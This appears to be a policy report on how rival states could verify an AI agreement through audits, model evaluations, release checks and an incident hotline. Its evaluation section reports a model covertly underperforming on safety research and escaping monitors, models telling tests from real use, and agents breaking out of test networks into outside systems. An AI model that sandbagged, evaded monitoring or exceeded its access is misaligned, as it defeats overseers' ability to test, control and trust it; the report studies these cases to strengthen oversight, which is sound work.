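| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to every model, training data, internal messages on safety, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties; tampered chips |
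| AAL-4, very high | Permanent; tamper-evident logs, checks built into chips, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that it followed its release rules, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.

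An AAL-1 test would meet the literal terms of clause 2 but would not satisfy State B, which wants a verifier because State A might cheat. Brundage and colleagues intended AAL-4 for parties in State B's position. They describe it as "treaty-grade" and think the US and China may eventually need it.

They also call AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 at least very difficult. AAL-4 needs chips that reliably report what they computed, logs that cover a company's whole infrastructure, a full accounting of its compute, and several audit teams that share no equipment or software. Hardly any of this exists in a form that would survive an attack by a state. Auditors would also have to take some chips apart to check for tampering, and some auditors would need security clearances.

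*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AAL-3 could be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments begin soon. That looks optimistic. Two of the paper's many contributors, Ben Harack and Robert Trager, estimated in the international verification study described earlier that checks on data-centre computing would take five years of serious effort. The cryptographic weaknesses announced on December 5 also make the last entry in the table less hypothetical.

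### From a threat model to a number

Suppose State A and State B want to test for cyber-attack capability. A competent evaluation has five parts:

1. The testers write a threat model, which sets out who might attack whom, and how. Here, a small criminal group without specialists uses the model to break into a regional hospital.
2. They turn the threat model into tasks: find a flaw in the hospital's software, write code that exploits it, move through the network and copy the patient records. The model attempts these on an isolated practice network.
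3. They try hard to draw out the model's full ability, a process known as elicitation. They give it hacking tools and plenty of computing time, let it check and retry its work, and perhaps train it further on similar tasks.
4. They measure a human baseline by giving the same tasks to people. If trained professionals also fail, the model's failure says little about how it compares with them.
5. They compare the result with a threshold that both states set beforehand, so that nobody can move it after seeing the score.

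The tasks have to be new to the model. DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built with an American government centre, shows how much work that takes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts prepared 600 questions about chemistry with both good and bad uses, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale keeps the data private because models learn widely distributed tests. It tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time. The best scored roughly 67%. Models that recognised a question as potentially harmful still usually answered it.

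Those scores measure knowledge, but they don't show whether a novice with the model could make anything dangerous. Testing that would take a novice trial of the kind described earlier. NIST, the US standards institute, is still working out how to run such trials well and is taking public comments on draft guidance until February 22, 2027.

Now suppose the model attempts the hospital break-in 300 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success were *p* on each attempt, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

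*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1% per attempt. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, and the same arithmetic applies to random checks of a log.

But 1% may not be low enough. At a 1% success rate, a criminal group that makes one attempt on each of 1,000 similar hospitals would break into about ten. The testers need about 3,000 trials without a success to lower the upper bound to 0.1%.

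The calculation also requires independent trials. If the 300 attempts are 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the testers have only ten independent observations. Their upper bound for the share of such tasks the model can do is then about 26%.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to the methods the testers tried. Someone who gives the model better tools might succeed one time in five, however many times the testers failed with the old ones. The agreement should therefore specify a minimum effort, such as hours of elicitation by specialists and a computing budget for each attempt. The testers should also report how much their results were still improving when they stopped, because a score that rose every week until the deadline is probably an underestimate.

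### Matching the tested model to the released one

A developer could send the testers one model and release another. The audit trail makes this harder, because both governments can keep a hash of the tested weights. At release they would check the match in three ways:

1. The developer hashes the weights it is about to release, and the testers compare the result with the hash from the test.
2. The machines that run the public service sign a statement of which weights they have loaded, using the attestation described earlier.
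3. The testers open ordinary customer accounts, send prompts to the public service and compare its answers with those of the tested copy. They repeat this at unannounced times.

Step 3 is a useful independent check because the attestation in step 2 has the weaknesses already described. Customers do not normally know the random seed behind an answer, so the testers would have to compare patterns across many answers. Brundage and colleagues call such a pattern a statistical signature, and they include this check from AAL-2 upwards.

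A hash doesn't show how much a model has changed. If the developer corrects one unwanted behavior with a final round of training, or compresses the model to run it more cheaply, the new hash will be completely different, though either change may be harmless. A workable rule is to give the model a short test whenever its hash changes, and the full test if the scores have moved by more than an agreed margin.

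The same weights can also be more dangerous in a different set-up. For example, testers might examine a model that can only write text, and a month later the developer might let it run code and browse the web. Brundage and colleagues call such changes configuration drift. Their many other examples include new instructions, looser filters and a different way of dividing requests among models. The developer should therefore log these settings too. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

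### Current practice in the United States

The main American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and had taken its present name by October 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the government for testing.

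CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop a release. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and in May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that created a second route. The government develops classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it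 with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not right before public release, so the developer could keep changing the model between the government's access and the public launch. Tanner and colleagues also point out that the order does not directly mention testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. It reduces NIST to a consultative role, and they could not tell whether the order's access arrangements would connect with CAISI's work or run alongside it.

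The details of the White House's voluntary AI testing framework might have answered this, but the public has not seen them. The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). More than a month later, it was still unpublished (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

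Secret tests are poor evidence for anyone outside the government, although there is a reasonable case for secrecy because a published threshold could reveal what the NSA considers a useful cyber-weapon. If State A ran clause 2 this way, State B would learn that a model had passed, but not what the test or the threshold was. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related complaint about the order, arguing that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on faith in institutions.

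Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June report in *The Wall Street Journal*, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the reported pause with two White House officials in a letter of June 26. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

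The pause seems only partial. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June, and an entry on its successor from August. The list also includes new guidance for testers. If the centre publishes findings on Chinese models but withholds those on American ones, foreign governments will find it hard to treat it as neutral.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*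 (2026).

According to the Associated Press story, critics of such moves worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while supporters say that closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is only $10 million a year, which would buy about ten AAL-2 audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate and leave nothing for other work.

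### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of CAISI, its American counterpart, so it can test more models in greater depth. It was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was the first government body of its kind. Like CAISI, it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot block a model. The two institutes have run joint tests, which give each government some evidence from outside its own system. But Britain and the United States are close allies, so their cooperation is limited evidence that rivals could do the same.

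China has no single equivalent. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight state bodies with a stake in frontier AI, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the security services and the army. A newer network called CnAISDA also does technical work. None of them has clear authority to judge the risks of a frontier model. Another candidate is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which in July launched an international initiative to pool tests and evaluation capacity.

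Chinese institutes support, in principle, testing that others can check. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) report on a World Internet Conference project they led, with contributors from the academy, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The project used public information to compare 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI, and found most of them weaker in evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. The group wants countries to coordinate their tests so that others can compare and review the results. Its report does not represent any government's position, but State B's negotiators could at least quote it.

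A rival can test a model without asking the developer if the model's weights are public. Anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and run any tests on their own machines. CAISI did this with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Testers get white-box access to the model but learn little about the company, and the developer cannot watch the tests.

For clause 2, however, such a test comes too late. If State B downloads State A's model and finds that it can help design a pathogen, everyone else who downloaded it can use it for that too, and State A cannot recall the copies. With a closed model, State B can buy an ordinary account, but the filters will be on and the developer may close the account.

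### Expertise in one office, authority in another

The Asia Society briefing calls the underlying problem an expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the people who know most about testing frontier models often lack political or regulatory power, and those with power often lack specialists who can judge a model. CAISI has the largest pool of such expertise in the US government but no control over releases. The NSA has far more influence in Washington, but its knowledge of cyber operations doesn't make it an expert on pathogens or on models that evade human control.

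The Energy Department is an exception, but only for nuclear and radiological weapons. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested, in a Top Secret environment, whether Anthropic's models can help with such weapons.

The US government can restrict a frontier model without an agreed evaluation process. In 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because foreign adversaries might get around its safeguards. The government has no settled rule for which test results should lead to such a restriction.

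In the invented case, State A's institute might report a dangerous model to a ministry where nobody can understand the report. Since clause 2 sets no pass mark, the release could go ahead on schedule. A better clause would automatically block the release after a failed test until a named minister overrules the result in writing and sends State B a copy. The minister could still make a bad decision, but ignoring the report would no longer let the release go ahead.

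### When a clean result misleads

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a November 2026 report from OpenAI, describes a case in which its GPT-6 Astra apparently was not trying to do well, contrary to what testers usually assume about a model. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. It did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The company did not find the exact cause.

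Those were research tasks, so they don't show that the model hides dangerous abilities in tests. As a rough estimate, a model with a true success rate of 1.6% per attempt would have about a 0.8% chance of failing 300 times in a row. If the same drop cut its success rate to 1%, that chance would be about 5%. A partial drop would rarely produce a clean result by itself. A model that deliberately failed every time would always produce one, so the 300-trial calculation would be useless.

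OpenAI's method suggests a partial remedy. Testers can give the model the same task twice, once framed as a safety test and once as routine work for a customer, and check whether its performance differs. They can also train the model on solved examples, which may bring out an ability it was withholding, or examine its internals for signs of deliberate failure. Training the model and examining its internals both require more access than AAL-1 normally provides.

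Framing the task as customer work helps only if the model does not recognize it as a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A made-up company name or a network with no other users can be enough to reveal a test. Testers also can't assume that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being watched, because during some cybersecurity tests in 2026 Claude models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems they had broken into were real.

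A short test makes all this worse because three weeks gives testers little time to investigate a suspicious failure. Testers also depend on the developer, which supplies the account, decides which version they see and answers their questions, and they may want to be invited back. Leading companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful. Evaluators who cannot choose what to examine have only limited access.

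Even a thorough test covers only the model as it was when tested. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors approve a well-behaved public product while the company runs a riskier version internally. Customers can also train a model further or connect it to tools that the testers never saw. Clause 2 covers none of this after release, so State B would need a separate promise to retest models in use.

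### How much power evaluators should have

These problems are all reasons to give evaluators stronger rights, and Congress is arguing about how far to go. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

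Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording. The following month, Amodei's own outline for legislation included government power to block risky training.

Without some form of approval for evaluators, a developer can look for the most lenient one. But few people can test frontier models well, and a slow licensing office could keep new firms out while models change every few months. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating an independent body to check their work, much as the US has done for the auditors of public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. For State A and State B, a short list of evaluators would be enough. Each government would propose names, and either could strike one.

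The court test would protect companies from an official who blocked a model on a hunch or for political reasons. The Asia Society briefing notes that some in the US see even a voluntary review as the beginning of a licensing system. But the court test is harder to defend on safety grounds, because evaluations rarely produce proof of an imminent catastrophe. If a model broke into the practice hospital in 6 of 300 attempts, the testers could show a judge that it was dangerous in the wrong hands, but not who would use it, against which hospital, or when.

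## Setting up a hotline for AI incidents

Even a good evaluation will miss some dangers that appear only once people are using the model. Clause 3 of the example agreement requires each state to warn the other of a serious AI incident within 24 hours. To do that, State A and State B need a hotline that is always staffed, a rule for when to use it, and an agreed format for the message.

A hotline lets states report AI incidents to each other, but it doesn't verify the reports. If State A reports that thieves have copied a model's weights, both states have a dated record of the claim, which State B can later check against the audit trail. Suppose State A said that staff discovered the theft on Tuesday, but the log shows that the company's security team began investigating the Friday before. State B then has good evidence that the warning came late.

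A state's failure to report an incident can also be evidence that it broke its commitment. State B might learn from a victim, a journalist or its own spies about an incident that State A never mentioned. To call that a breach, State B still has to show that the incident was serious enough to report and that State A's side knew about it.

If State B independently discovered enough incidents, it could estimate how many State A isn't reporting. Suppose State A has sent 30 warnings, and State B has independently discovered eight incidents, six of which were among the 30. State A then seems to report 6/8, or 75%, of its incidents, which would put the true total at 30/0.75 = 40 and the number of unreported ones at ten. With only eight cases, however, the 95% confidence interval for the reporting rate runs from 35% to 97%. The 75% estimate is also probably too high, because State A has the most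 reason to report the incidents that State B can find on its own.

### How earlier hotlines performed

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June, and it opened on August 30, 1963. The link carried text by teleprinter rather than voice, because written messages are harder to mistranslate and give leaders time to think. Operators at the Pentagon staffed the American end around the clock, and the two sides exchanged test messages every hour.

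No rule determined what should trigger a message, so leaders used the link when they saw fit. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 they exchanged about 20 messages. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the link to tell the Soviet premier why they were flying. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the US was joining the war. The equipment worked equally well in December 1979, when President Carter used the link to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter publicly called this false.

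The military lines between the US and China have a worse record, mainly because China often did not want to talk. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would discuss it. The two defence ministries have had a dedicated telephone link since 2008, but when the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's immediate request for a call between the defence secretary and his Chinese counterpart. In August 2022 China had cancelled talks between senior commanders in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. China has tended to treat such contacts as a reward for good relations, so they stop when relations are bad and a misunderstanding is most dangerous.

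The US and Russia set up a hotline for cyber incidents in June 2013. Their technical teams would exchange details of attacks, and a telephone would connect a White House official with one at Russia's Security Council. The two governments would send urgent questions about attacks that seemed to come from each other's territory through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are always open and had exchanged notices about missiles since the late 1980s. On October 31, 2016, the Obama administration used the centers to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. Russia confirmed receipt the next day and sent a denial after the vote. The centers work better for routine notices. In November 2024, when relations were very poor, Russia used them to announce a missile launch against Ukraine roughly half an hour in advance.

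The nearest precedent for clause 3 is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments had adopted by September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. When the reactor exploded on April 26, Soviet officials told no other country. Two days later, radiation set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 km away, and Soviet officials admitted the accident that evening. The convention requires a state to give notice "forthwith" if an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for safety there. The state must tell the affected countries, directly or through the IAEA, and give the accident's time, place and nature. Each member names a contact point that others can reach at any hour. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

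Japan notified the IAEA on the first day of the Fukushima disaster in 2011. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident worked less well in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments whether they had had an accident, and none reported one. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source.

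In these cases, the hotlines worked best when the sender wanted to keep its own actions from being misread, as Johnson did, and worst when the message would have been an accusation or a confession. Many AI incidents would call for a confession, and they may not be detected the way Chernobyl was. Radiation from Chernobyl drifted across borders and set off sensors, but a copied model would not trigger a similar alarm.

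### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and China are now trying to set up a hotline for AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks, tariff cuts and a trade truce among the results of those two summits. On September 20, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal left out export controls on chips, the subject most likely to prevent an agreement.

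Five days later the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to establish a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) confirms both in two sentences. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the American one refers to "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed on that term, but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. The term is probably only branding, but a duty officer who took it literally could decide that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent was outside the channel's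 scope.

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models.

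A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents the two sides would report, or what either should do after an alert. The governments had also given no response time beyond the word "swiftly". The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

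Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The Chinese state news agency's account does not mention the incident channel or the dialogue planned for November. The leaders' next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami later in December, where Ng says they are expected to meet.

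If each government reports incidents involving its own models, as Bessent described, it is unclear who should report an attack by American criminals using a Chinese model that anyone can download. China's government might not know about the attack, and the US government might think China should report it. It would be safer for whichever government first learns of an incident to report it, regardless of who made the model.

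China's commerce ministry said that the two countries held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This unusual setting got the subject onto the agenda quickly, but it could make the channel a bargaining chip. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and China has cut off military contacts over a political quarrel before. A separate agreement on crisis communication between the two armed forces is still pending. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, describes such mechanisms as an effort to make stability outlast the warmth between the two leaders. An AI channel with its own written agreement and staff would have a better chance of doing so.

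### Deciding which incidents to report

Escalation criteria specify which incidents one party must report to another, and how fast. Criteria that are too strict allow a state to stay silent about a developing disaster, but if they are too loose, duty officers receive so many warnings that they stop reading them carefully.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria, borrowing from public health, finance, aviation and existing AI laws. An assessor asks:

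1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how sure is anyone of that?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as some exclude military systems?
3. Is it on a short list that needs no proof of harm? The list covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor judges them as a group.
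5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and was the harm severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
6. Does containing it require more than one country?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If people only narrowly averted it, did it expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The assessor labels an incident "escalate" if it needs international coordination and "alert" if others should only know about it. The assessor discards all other incidents.

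The team then ran ten documented incidents through the questions and varied the details to see when the answer changed. For five of the incidents, the answer was "escalate". In one, a group linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Two involved Russian influence operations, one of which spread propaganda across the web so that chatbots would repeat it. The other two were a large number of sexualised fake images made with the chatbot Grok and a pattern of psychological harm among chatbot users.

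The assessors rated two cases as "alert". In one, security researchers had found an exposed database containing 1.5 million access tokens at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, a coding agent had publicly attacked a programmer who rejected its work. The assessors discarded the remaining three cases. Nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Israel's reported use of AI to choose targets fell under the military exclusion. In the last case, OpenAI had allegedly failed to alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, but AI was not part of the cause.

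The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, but less reliably for slow harms. Gomez and colleagues explain that the fake images and the psychological harm reached "escalate" because the assessors judged many small cases together. However, they report that neither incident reached level 4 in any category of harm, and the severity test requires level 4 in at least one. The assessors therefore seem to have relied on judgement where the written rule was not enough, and State A's assessors might have judged differently. The people who designed the criteria also ran the test, and all ten cases were incidents that someone had thought worth recording. The test therefore provides some evidence about missed incidents but very little about how many false alarms the criteria would raise in a normal week.

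### Why rules miss incidents

The same paper attributes missed incidents to four patterns in the design of current rules. The most important one for clause 3 is waiting for proof of harm. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, a developer has to report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to harm such as death or injury. The developer can see the theft but may never see the harm, which happens on someone else's computers. By the time a victim turns up, it is too late to stop the thief. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible damage is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. In public health, a single case of smallpox is enough to require a report.

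A hotline should group incidents that share a cause rather than judge them one at a time. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 fake images an hour, or 160,000 a day at that rate. No single image would justify a call to a foreign government, and 160,000 separate warnings would be absurd, but one warning about the common cause would be reasonable. EU rules already require banks to combine incidents that share a root cause.

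Some legal thresholds are also impossible to apply in practice. The EU's AI Act counts a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, but an engineer can't identify such a breach from a server log. SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, are clear but exclude many incidents.

Finally, most rules assume that an incident has a beginning and an end, but some harms are ongoing. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that number were enough to trigger an alert, the alerts would be constant. Banks face a similar problem with fraud, and they raise an alert when losses exceed an agreed level. If the figure for ChatGPT rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, for example, that would be more than 200,000 additional people a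 week and worth investigating. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, which they have not yet done. This sort of monitoring also belongs in a regular meeting such as the US-China dialogue, since a hotline is for matters that cannot wait until the next meeting.

Two of the ten cases look different when the parties are rivals. If State B's intelligence service uses a State A model to break into State A's power grid, State A should escalate under the criteria, but it would be informing the suspect. It might still do so, as the Obama administration did in 2016, but the message would be a protest and might reveal how State A detected the attack. The military exclusion is harder to accept, because a malfunctioning military AI system is the incident most likely to start a war by accident. State A and State B should either remove that exclusion or make sure that a separate military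 line covers such incidents.

### What existing laws require

The triggers and deadlines in current rules vary widely:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; injury or death after theft of weights or loss of control; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
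| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU financial rules (DORA) | Computer failures and attacks that pass set thresholds, such as 100,000 clients affected or more than 24 hours' duration | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware of it |
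| World Health Organization (WHO) rules | Always: smallpox, wild polio, a new human influenza or SARS. Otherwise: any event that meets two of four tests | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event |

The WHO's four tests are whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. Gomez and colleagues found only one trigger in the AI laws that requires no confirmed harm, the deception trigger in SB 53. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes a little further than the AI Act because signatories promise to report a serious security breach, including theft of a model's weights, within five days.

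Of the AI deadlines, only California's rule for imminent danger would let a state meet clause 3. If State A copied SB 53, a developer could lawfully wait 15 days before telling its own government about an incident, and State A would then be two weeks late in telling State B. The financial and health rules are much quicker, partly because they accept an incomplete first report. Under DORA, a bank's first notice is due within hours and doesn't have to explain the cause. A fuller report follows within 72 hours of that notice, and a final one within a month.

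California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so its deception trigger would not apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026. Kaplan's figures showed the same weakness in clause 1.

Whether an incident must be reported can depend on how the criteria are worded. EconoTimes reports that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If Australia were State B, it would certainly want to know about the incident. SB 53 would not require a report unless the model also deceived OpenAI, because nobody died and nothing was damaged. Under the list of eight criteria, the incident would call for immediate escalation if it counts as a loss of control, and otherwise probably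 for an alert as a near miss.

### Clause 3 and its first message

To fill the gaps in clause 3, the two states could combine a short list with a test, as the WHO does:

> Each state will warn the other within 24 hours after any developer or official in its territory has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, that a frontier model has acted outside its developer's control on other people's systems, or that a model has given real help towards a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. The same applies to any other AI incident that meets at least two of these tests: it is severe, it could spread across a border, it could be mistaken for an attack, and it exposes a weakness that the other state's systems share. No proof of harm is needed. Incidents with a common cause count as one. The state that receives a warning will confirm receipt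 within one hour.

Under the wording "any developer or official", the reporting period begins once a company's engineer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened, even if no minister has heard about it yet. State A would therefore need a law requiring developers to tell the government within perhaps six hours, which would leave the government 18 hours.

The first message below is invented, like the rest of the example agreement. An AI agent at a State A company has got out of its practice network during a security test.

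> This is message 1 on incident 7, sent from State A to State B on March 14 at 08:40 UTC. An AI agent under test at a company in State A entered computers outside the test, including some at a water utility in State B. The incident began on March 12 at about 22:00 UTC and was discovered on March 13 at 19:15 UTC. The company cut the agent's internet access at 20:05 UTC that day. No part of our government ordered or intended this. We do not know whether the agent left any code behind or entered other systems. We have attached the utility's name, the network addresses the agent used, and the fingerprint of our incident record at 08:30 UTC. We will send the next message by 14:40 UTC, even if we have nothing new. Please confirm receipt.

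State A sent the message 13 hours and 25 minutes after the discovery, meeting the deadline with more than ten hours to spare. If the clock had started with the incident itself, State A would have been nearly 11 hours late. That would have been harsh on a company that acted within an hour of noticing the problem. But starting the clock at discovery favors companies that monitor less, so State A's law should also require developers to monitor their models, and State B should ask why nobody noticed the agent for 21 hours.

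In the message, State A separates what it knows from what it doesn't. It offers no theory about the cause because an early guess is likely to be wrong, and State B might later treat the correction as proof that State A lied. State A includes the sentence about its government's intentions for the same reason that Johnson explained his aircraft. State B's defenders may already have spotted an intruder from State A in a water utility, and without the warning they would reasonably suspect an attack.

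The fingerprint, a hash, will let inspectors check later that nobody has altered the March 14 version of the incident record. The record will grow as the investigation continues, so each later message should include a new hash. The shared playbook should specify what State B's utility does with the addresses.

### When the line fails

The simplest way a hotline can fail is that nobody answers. A duty to warn is not much use if the other side doesn't have to answer, and the American and Chinese militaries never had a reliable duty to do so. The WHO's rules also offer a model here. If the WHO hears of a possible outbreak from another source and asks a government about it, the government must reply or at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. State A and State B could adopt the same rule, so that either could ask about an incident it had discovered itself and get an answer on the record.

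They should also call each other at random times to check that the hotline is staffed. If State B's desk is secretly empty for eight hours every night, each call has a one-in-three chance of going unanswered. Ten calls would have a 98% chance of exposing the gap, since 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98. An unanswered test call is a small breach, but it is one that both sides can prove, unlike most breaches in this field.

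A warning can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw what looked like an American missile rising off Norway, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first known time. The object was a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crews. An AI warning has to pass through more people, from a duty officer to those who understand models and then to those who can give orders. The Asia Society briefing found that these are seldom the same people.

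Fear of the consequences gives a state a stronger reason than laziness to stay silent about an AI incident. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. Within days, dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. Any health minister watching would have learned that reporting openly can hurt the country that does it. A state that admits to losing a model's weights can expect lawsuits, falling share prices and demands for sanctions.

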